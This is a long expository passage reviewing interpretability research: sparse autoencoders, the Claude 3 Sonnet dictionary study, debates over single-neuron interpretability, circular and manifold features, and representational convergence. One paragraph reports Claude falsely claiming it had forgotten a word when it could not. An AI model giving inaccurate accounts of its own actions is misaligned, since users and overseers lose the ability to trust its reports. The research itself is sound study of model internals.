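A solution that relies entirely on correlations between words needs smaller weights than one that rebuilds every word separately. Rebuilding each word separately requires directions with a length of about 1, so the squared lengths for 10,000 words add up to about 10,000. In a 1,000-dimensional layer, the solution based on correlations needs a total of only about 1,000. Accordingly, Prieto and colleagues saw such solutions mainly when the layer was very narrow or when training penalised large weights. With 200 dimensions, words formed clusters by meaning. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but reappeared when the researchers penalised large weights. The twelve months formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months in which they usually occur.

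This supports Nava and Wyart's conclusion that orderly geometry can come from word statistics alone. It also affects generalisation, because a network that relies on December to help reconstruct Christmas has built their correlation into how it represents both. Prieto and colleagues note that this interference will fit new texts less well when correlations there differ from those in the training data.

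### Learning the directions from activations

In the toy model, researchers know the features in advance. In a language model they have only activations, and they have to estimate the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. For an activation h, the first half computes a strength for every dictionary entry, aᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + cᵢ), and the second half rebuilds the activation as ĥ = c + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …. Here eᵢ is the entry's reading direction, dᵢ is its writing direction, and the c's are biases. Training minimises the average of

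‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activation. The second penalises every active entry, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets how heavily sparsity is weighted against accuracy. The penalty includes ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the writing direction, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. To train the autoencoder, researchers run the language model on a large amount of unlabelled text, record the activations at one layer, and adjust the dictionary by gradient descent.

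The entries in the resulting list have no names, so researchers interpret an entry by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and proposing a description. They then check whether the described concept is present whenever the entry is active. They also use steering, which means holding the entry's strength at a chosen value while the language model runs, to see whether the output changes in line with the description.

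### The Claude 3 Sonnet study

Until 2024, researchers had applied this method mostly to small models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model. For each dictionary, fewer than 300 entries were active per token on average, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the originals. Many entries in the larger dictionaries were "dead", or never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

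| Dictionary entries | Dead entries | Entries descended from "San Francisco" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11 |

The best-known entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active on descriptions in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, and on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. A larger model, Claude 3 Opus, scored about a thousand activating passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match) and rated all the strong activations highly consistent with the description. When the researchers held the entry at ten times its highest normal value, the model being studied described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

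The tests on computer code are more informative. One entry was active on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. It was also active on division by zero and other errors, so "typo" was too narrow a description. When the researchers forced its activation up on correct code, the model produced an invented error message. When they forced it down on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the fault. Another entry was active on functions that add numbers, including functions that do so only by calling another function. When the researchers held this entry's activation high, the model gave 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

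These experiments show that the directions can control behaviour, but not that the model relies on them in the same way at ordinary strengths, since the researchers often set entries to several times their normal maximum. Templeton and colleagues also ran a less extreme experiment, in which they switched off entries that were already active. For the sentence "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", two entries had the largest effect on the continuation "sad". One responded to a wish to be alone and the other to sadness. This experiment is closer to Harding's test of whether a system uses the information in a state.

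The checks on descriptions are also one-sided. They indicate that the bridge is present when its entry is strongly active, but Templeton and colleagues found it hard to measure how reliably an entry responds when its concept is present.

### How good the dictionaries are

The rebuilt activations may be missing about a third of the original variance, and the dictionaries are missing many concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. They estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion live entries to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. They thought that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computation than training the language model.

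They reply that a concept without its own entry may still be present in the rebuilt activation, because entries combine. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" together pick out New York City. The share of variance is also a poor guide to what matters. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which the direction of greatest variance had almost no effect on a model's output beyond the first token. An ordinary autoencoder still used 593 entries for that direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two. The percentage alone therefore doesn't show whether a missing third of the variance is mostly harmless or includes something essential.

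A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct data well without finding the right directions. In 2026 experiments summarised by Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the directions. A third design recovered 99.9% of them, so not every sparse autoencoder fails in this way.

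#### Splitting and absorption

The entries also change as the dictionary grows. In the Sonnet study, one "San Francisco" entry became eleven more specific ones, which is known as splitting. A less obvious problem is absorption, where a general entry for "words beginning with S" may stay inactive on "snake" because the entry for "snake" already encodes that information. The general entry then has exceptions that are missing from its description.

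The training objective encourages this. Suppose an activation is (1, 1). Rebuilding it from entries along (1, 0) and (0, 1) adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the sparsity penalty, while using a single entry of length 1 pointing along (1, 1) adds about 1.41. When two features often occur together, giving the combination its own entry therefore lowers the penalty, whether or not the language model treats the combination as a unit. In SAEBench, a comparison of more than 200 dictionaries on two small language models, Karvonen and colleagues found that widening the dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 entries improved reconstruction for every design but worsened absorption for all except one. The exception, Matryoshka, trains nested dictionaries so that the smaller ones must also reconstruct activations on their own.

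Splitting is a problem if the entries are supposed to be the network's own features, because their number and boundaries then shouldn't depend on the dictionary size a researcher chose. If the question is only whether an entry is useful, defenders can fairly reply that splitting just changes the level of detail, as a larger-scale map shows streets where a smaller-scale one shows a city. Absorption is more serious, because it means an inactive entry is no evidence that its concept is absent.

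#### Simple baselines

Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders have also done poorly against simpler methods. In 2025 Wu and colleagues compared the autoencoders with prompting, further training, probes and the difference between average activations with and without a concept. They were not competitive at steering or detecting concepts. The same year, Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes built on dictionary entries in conditions that should have favoured them, such as scarce data and wrong labels. In every condition, ordinary logistic regression on the activations did better on average.

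Autoencoders can also score well on some tests when parts of them are barely trained. Korznikov and colleagues left parts of an autoencoder at or near their random starting values and trained the rest. A language model's rating of the entries' descriptions fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. Other tests do distinguish learning from chance. Dictionaries trained on a chess-playing model reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for dictionaries trained on a random network of the same design, though simple linear probes scored 0.98.

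The best argument for dictionaries is that an autoencoder can find concepts nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe requires someone to name the concept and collect examples of it. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, which a transformer can't do, and it falsely replied that it had. They found that an entry for internal conflict was active just before this reply, which they hadn't predicted. When they increased that entry's activation, the model gave the word and stated that it couldn't forget it. This is a good reason to use dictionaries for exploration, but current evidence favours the simpler methods for detecting a concept that researchers can already name.

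### Whether the hypothesis could be false

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026), Lee, Canby and colleagues object to the hypothesis itself rather than to a method. They counted 612 papers that had mentioned it by name by the end of 2025, up from five by the end of 2022, and argue that many rely on it without stating it in a form that evidence could refute.

The claim that *all* features are directions can be refuted, and Lee and colleagues think it has been, for instance by models that represent the days of the week in a circle. The weaker claim that *some* features are directions is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample wasn't one of the features they meant. They can also redefine the feature, and if they can do so without limit, the hypothesis predicts nothing. Still, one such redefinition was a real discovery.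 In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces were only 62–75% accurate, but probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%.

Lee and colleagues also identify a mismatch between theory and evidence. Several mathematical arguments for linear representation apply only to a model's final layer, where a matrix multiplication turns the activation into scores for the next token, but most experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. These arguments therefore don't justify using a probe or an autoencoder in a middle layer, although some papers cite them for that purpose.

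They propose limiting each claim to one model, one layer, one feature and one collection of data. The feature is linearly represented in that layer if some linear map predicts it from the layer's activations on that data with an average error below a stated tolerance. The model *uses* the representation if a specified change to it produces the corresponding change in the output. For example, the claim "A linear probe at layer 12 of this model tells French from other languages in these texts with less than 2% error" could easily turn out to be false.

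The first half of this definition tests whether a feature is linearly readable, not whether the network built the activation as a sum, a distinction Garg and colleagues make. One can be true without the other, as with the two features that share one number. Those features fail the test under squared error, but when both are rare they pass if error is measured as the share of wrong yes-or-no answers, because a threshold on h detects each one. The claim must therefore include the error measure, as Lee and colleagues require.

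A defender of the hypothesis could answer that such narrow claims explain little. Critics made the same objection to Harding's decision to tie representation to a task. Superposition doesn't need the strong version, since a layer can store overlapping directions for many features and represent others differently. But the weak version can't predict anything about a new model without some account of *which* features will be linear. The survey describes a first step by Merullo and colleagues (2025), who found that relations such as country and capital tend to be linear when the pairs occur together often in the training data, while rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives, tend not to be. Lee and colleagues note that nobody has established whether frequency is the cause, or the only cause.

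## The view that single neurons are already meaningful

A single neuron is also a direction in activation space, the axis along which only its own activation changes. If a network's concepts lay along these axes, researchers could study it one neuron at a time without first learning a dictionary. Many gave up that hope after 2020 because some neurons appeared to respond to unrelated things. Nick Cammarata, who now works at the AI company Goodfire, had helped convince them, but in October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread the evidence.

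### The neuron for cats and cars

Elhage and colleagues describe an ideal case in which each neuron of an image classifier responds to one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. Researchers reverse-engineering InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, found some neurons like this, including a family of curve detectors. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that this picture is appealing because, if each neuron corresponds to a simple concept, one can hope to work out the network's algorithm from the connections between neurons, much as one reads a program whose variables have sensible names.

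Polysemantic neurons spoiled this plan. The most famous one, 4e:55 in InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, so a strong connection from it to a later neuron could mean two different things. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons, which they interpreted as superposition. On this interpretation, the network combines unrelated concepts only because they rarely interfere, and many other combinations would have worked almost as well, so the particular mixture in a neuron means almost nothing.

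Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret than those in the vision model InceptionV1. Cammarata recalls that in 2023 Anthropic's researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0. A project he started at OpenAI the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders as a remedy, and these also had some success on InceptionV1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that they revealed curve detectors that no single neuron had shown, and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. In August 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson) still started from the premise that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context.

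### Cammarata's rereading

Cammarata now thinks that neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape, which cat faces and car fronts share. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese trade-press account of the essay, explains the earlier mistake. Researchers used to adjust a synthetic image until it activated the neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training photographs included so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in these images. Cammarata's team restricted the procedure to patterns of activation that real photographs produce, and also looked for what suppressed the neuron most. Flames, foxes' pointed faces and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat activated it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it. This is good evidence for the new description, since one wouldn't expect a neuron that detects cats or cars to respond to flames.

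The dog neurons have a similar explanation. According to Leiphone, they detect whether an object faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. The car signal passes through them and then to separate circuits for cars and dogs. Cammarata adds that nothing later in the network uses the supposedly hidden combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

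Cammarata also built a cleaner InceptionV1. The original's last layer had almost no neurons that were easy to interpret, which he blames on design faults that made the later layers overflow. His version has the same size and training data but newer design features, and he finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Where the small ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, the large ones had several neurons for specific kinds. He also retrained the original design and followed its least legible neurons, which turned out to be spreading to related things in reasonable ways. He offers this as a reply to the objection that a readable redesign shows little about the original network.

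In an experiment described by Leiphone, Cammarata cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The ten neurons were still interpretable but responded to broader features, with one "curves and rings" neuron replacing ten detectors for different angles. This is evidence against the idea that a layer with too few neurons must mix unrelated features. The evidence would be stronger if the features were rarer, because the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues shared dimensions among features only when each feature was usually absent, and curves and circles are common in photographs.

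#### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron in training begins responding to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic. Leiphone gives the example of a neuron that might respond first to rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to green broccoli.

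#### Poles and the audit of Qwen3-32B

The essay's best-known figure is about "poles", the two signs a neuron's activation can take. A ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number, but the neurons in most current language models can. Each computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one of them, the gate, through a smooth relative of ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other sum. If the gate comes out at 4 and the other sum is −3, the activation is −12. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector w to the residual stream, so it adds a multiple of w at its positive pole and subtracts one at its negative pole. The two poles can respond to different inputs, so auditors describe them separately.

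In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". For instance, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. Cammarata thinks a single score is only a rough guide, and he included one because early readers felt lost without it.

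### Circuits made of neurons

Other researchers had already found uses for single neurons. In November 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of sparse-autoencoder entries. In the published version, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. After "The parents" the model should prefer "are" to "is", and the difference between the two scores, m, measures how strongly it does. They kept a chosen set of neurons, replaced the activation of every other neuron by its average, and computed

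faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the full model − m with nothing),

where "nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. If the full model prefers "are" by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3.8, and the fully averaged model not at all, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, averaging only the circuit's neurons, which should destroy the preference.

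About 200 neurons came close to a perfect score on both tests. Earlier studies had less favourable results partly because they compared autoencoders with the coordinates of the MLP's output, which are no more special than those of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues used the hidden units instead, and this alone made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. A better method of scoring each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap.

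Arora and colleagues also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked out 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from 257 important ones and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions. These interventions show that the neurons affect the answer. But picking 23 neurons out of 257 by hand makes the circuit look simpler than it is, and they concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

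### Testing the descriptions

Cammarata's essay is informal. Its companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more of the measurements. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many smaller MLPs, called "experts", and a router sends each token to a few of them. The paper makes three claims.

- **Few neurons matter at a time.** When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, rose by only 2.9%.
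- **Each neuron has few roles.** They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped the occasions on which it fires into "modes". Most neurons have one mode, or one that matters far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes.
- **Short descriptions predict firing.** AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. From the description alone, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations, token by token, with values guessed from the description. The guesses repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

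The 73% is the more informative score. Random text is an easy contrast, because the description "Colorado" can pass even if the neuron also fires for Utah. Barely trained autoencoders have also scored well on tests of their descriptions. Replacing the activations tests whether the description captures the information the rest of the network depends on. But this test covers only the strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

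### The count across 23 models

The sparsity figure came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, need on each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary, or "dense", models, the share of neurons needed fell as the models got larger. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed rose about twentyfold.

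| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These numbers are compatible with Transluce's 200 neurons, because choosing between "is" and "are" is only a small part of predicting a token, while the larger numbers cover everything the model does to predict ordinary text. They are also compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron can have one clear function and still be one of 286,000 involved. But they limit how useful readable neurons are, since nobody can follow an explanation with that many parts unless something groups them.

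inneratom-ai also found reasons to discount the original figure. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one expert that processes every token. When its neurons are counted too, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, compared with the 7.8% of expert neurons that the paper reports. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Sorting the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. It is unknown whether this is also true of the model that Goodfire tested.

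### Compression in the residual stream only

Even if a transformer's neurons are readable, the rest of the model could still use superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes that a well-trained model with no spare capacity compresses features in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. The stream needs compression more because the neurons of every layer write to the same limited set of dimensions. If the neurons also used overlapping codes, Linsefors expects that interference would create too much noise and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. A Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into working parts also produced fewer parts in the MLPs than there are neurons.

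Some support for this view comes from a toy model that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. According to *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, the model's advantage came from an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training targets, and vanished without it. This removes one apparent example of a network computing more functions than it has neurons, but it does not prove that trained language models never do so.

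If Linsefors is right, both camps have been describing something real, but in different parts of the network. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet on the residual stream, where Linsefors does expect compression, while Cammarata and Transluce study the hidden units of MLPs.

### Facts, and what counts as one concept

Some critics doubt that the essay changes much. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic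 impression. Cammarata concedes that some readers have taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

Cammarata's 90% is the share of neuron poles that have a recognisable job, whereas Hilton's 0.01% is a judgement of how much of a model's workings anyone can explain. The two figures are compatible, because someone could label every neuron correctly and still be unable to say how 286,000 of them produce a particular answer.

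Several of the disputes are about facts. Leiphone reports that Cammarata found autoencoder features respond to a several times broader range of inputs than the original neurons do. This is difficult to reconcile with *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, in which autoencoders produced narrower features. Comparing the same layers with the same measure could settle the question, as could independent labelling of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, which inneratom-ai plan to do. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that results may also depend on the texts researchers choose.

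No amount of data would settle some other disputes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a Llama neuron that fires on a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two unrelated jobs if judged by its inputs, but only one if judged by its output, because in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap judge by output, and find that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts *at once* in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their figure and Cammarata's 2–4% therefore measure different things. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what one takes a single concept to be, which is why they classify neurons by computational role first.

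Recursive generalization is especially exposed to this problem. Almost any two things are related through enough intermediate steps, so no neuron could ever count as an arbitrary mixture. The testable part of the idea is the order in which a neuron's responses develop. For example, the neuron must start responding to "diy" after "iy" and before "do it yourself". Cammarata says this pattern holds everywhere he has watched neurons grow.

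The number of concepts may not matter much in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, and used them without further training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

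## The view that a list of separate features is the wrong description

A dictionary of directions and a catalogue of labelled neurons are both lists of separate features. Researchers can use such a list to see that a text mentions Monday, but not that Tuesday comes next. Some researchers think such relations are the more important part of what a network learns. They base this on concepts that form circles or curves, signs that separately trained networks arrange their inputs alike, and two networks that draw the same picture in very different ways.

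### Concepts that are shapes

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, keep the linear representation hypothesis's idea that an activation is a sum of features, but let each feature be a low-dimensional vector in its own subspace instead of a multiple of one direction. They count a two-dimensional feature as genuine only if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. Latitude and longitude might fail this test because they can vary independently, and dog breeds might fail because a word usually names only one breed. A circle passes because a point's position along one axis always limits its position along the other.

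They looked for such features by grouping sparse-autoencoder entries that point in similar directions. In two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, some groups represented the days of the week or the months, arranged in calendar order around a circle.

Calendar arithmetic is easy if the days of the week are arranged on a circle. If the days are numbered from Monday (0) to Sunday (6), day a sits at an angle of a × 360/7 degrees, or about 51.4° per day. Moving forward three days is then a rotation by 154.3°. Starting from Saturday, at 257.1°, this gives 411.4°, which is the same angle as 51.4°, or Tuesday. The same rotation works for all seven starting days, with no extra rule for passing the end of the week, so a network that learns the rotation from Monday to Thursday also has the one from Tuesday to Friday. If each day instead has its own perpendicular direction, a matrix can still shift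 the days by three, but it needs a separate rule for each day, and learning where Monday goes doesn't help with Tuesday.

To find out whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. They then moved the activation at the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer. Later layers therefore get the starting day from the circle. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 of 49 right, about what guessing would give.

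The experiment doesn't show that the models find the answer by rotation. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B instead works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then converting 14 to February. When they took the part of the activation that carries the sum in "6+8=" and copied it into a question about months, the model usually answered February. The circle of months was missing where the model did the addition and appeared only several layers later. The addition does use circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. On a circle of period 10, 4 and 14 share a position, which gives their last digit.

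It is also doubtful that the positions between two days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Tuesday" moves the activation towards Monday, as if the circle were continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3°, about as far as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by more than an hour. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states in a circle. For weekdays, a list of the seven days in order would therefore leave out very little. But Gupta and colleagues note that days are discrete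 anyway, and that a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

#### Counting characters

Quantities provide stronger evidence that models represent some things as shapes. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model receives only tokens, so it has to keep count of the characters. The researchers averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve, or one-dimensional manifold, with six dimensions accounting for 95% of their variance. A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 counts distinguishable, and 150 perpendicular directions would use too many dimensions.

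The curve also lets the model compare the count with the line width. If each were a single number, an attention head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing with no peak at the end of the line. The dot product of two arrows of fixed length is highest when they point the same way. The head rotates one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the dot product peak just before the line ends. Several heads do this with different offsets, because one alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

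Interventions support this account. When Gurnee and colleagues erased the six dimensions, the model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the values in those dimensions with their average for a different count, they could change whether the model started a new line before the word "aluminum".

But the same study also supports describing the model with a list of features. Ten dictionary entries, each active over a range of counts, follow the curve closely enough to reconstruct it. Gurnee and colleagues regard the entries and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. The list breaks the mechanism into many small pieces, which they call a "complexity tax". The curve is simpler but hard to find unless researchers already know which quantity to look for.

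### One geometry for different networks

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their training data and objectives. It argues that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and that training favours simple solutions. It also proves that in an idealised world, where every event has exactly one picture and one description, certain learners would arrive at the same similarities between events whether they learned from the pictures or the descriptions.

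Two networks may have different numbers of neurons, so researchers compare which inputs each one places close together. For n inputs, let A(i) and B(i) be the sets of the k inputs nearest to input i in the two networks. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is

(1/n) Σ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k,

the average share of neighbours that the two networks have in common. If they agree on three of the ten nearest neighbours of a beach photograph, that photograph scores 0.3. To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers give one the pictures and the other the captions.

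Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly to one another. On 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, better language models also agreed more with vision models, although neither kind had trained on the other's data. Agreement was scored as the average share of an item's 10 nearest neighbours that two models have in common. The highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. Chance would give 10/1,023, or about 0.01, so some of the agreement is real, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

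#### What survives the critiques

Some of the apparent convergence came from the measurements. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that some scores rise by chance in wider networks. Deeper networks also score higher because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions among the pictures and found a threshold τ that scores on shuffled data rarely exceed. A raw score s then becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. With τ = 0.3, a score of 0.4 becomes 0.14.

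Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a score that compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs. After this correction, its correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while that of the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

Even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. Among 1,024 pictures, two models may have the same nearest neighbours because nothing closer is available. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the agreement score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, the nearest neighbour of a car picture might be a car in the same pose for the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for the language model.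 Pairs of models of the same kind did not show this drop. Text and image models therefore seem to share broad categories but not the finer arrangement within them.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply that the agreement isn't only local. They connected all the inputs with a minimum spanning tree, the network of links with the smallest total length. More capable models shared more of these links, even after calibration, but the trend flattened when the links also had to have similar lengths. This is weaker evidence about global structure than it looks, because the tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, which makes at least half of its links local.

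Some of the similarity seems to come from shared design rather than from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports that untrained language models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 after training.

Low similarity scores can also be misleading. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) consider two networks that represent the same n features in m dimensions, each using its own set of overlapping directions. If the directions are random and independent, the expected CKA is roughly m/(m + n), or about 0.09 for 1,000 features in 100 dimensions. Two networks that share only some of their features can score higher if they compress them less. When Liu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to recover the features before comparing the networks, the scores rose, both in simulations and in trained vision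 models.

Their proofs cover CKA and similar linear scores, not the nearest-neighbour score, so they don't explain Koepke's result. But they do reverse the argument about lists, because if Liu and colleagues are right, two networks may have the list of features in common, while the geometry partly reflects how each network happened to pack them in. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but concedes that nobody agrees on what networks converge to. For text and images, the evidence is good for broad categories but poor for anything finer.

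### The same picture from different insides

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) doubt that good performance requires good internal organisation. They propose that ordinary training tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation", in which separate parts of a network do the same job in different contexts (fracture) and parts that should be independent interfere with one another (entanglement).

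The main evidence for this view comes from networks that each draw one picture. Such a network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour. Each hidden neuron also has an activation for every pixel, so researchers can display those activations as an image and see how the network builds up the picture.

Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw skulls that look identical. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the most interesting of 15 variants, without a fixed goal. The researchers gave the second network the same layout but random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the first network's skull. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons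 show disorderly patterns, and symmetry appears only at the output.

In the bred network, changing one weight alters the height of the mouth and changing another makes the skull wink, but the picture still shows a skull. In the trained network, changing a single weight distorts the picture and usually breaks its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues also looked for orderly features in the trained network along directions other than those of individual neurons. They found none when they rotated its activations to their main axes of variation, and changing many weights at once in random combinations still produced disorder.

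They attribute the contrast mainly to the order of learning. Picbreeder's visitors found symmetrical shapes long before they found anything resembling a skull, so the later features built on that symmetry. Gradient descent instead fitted the network to the finished picture from the start.

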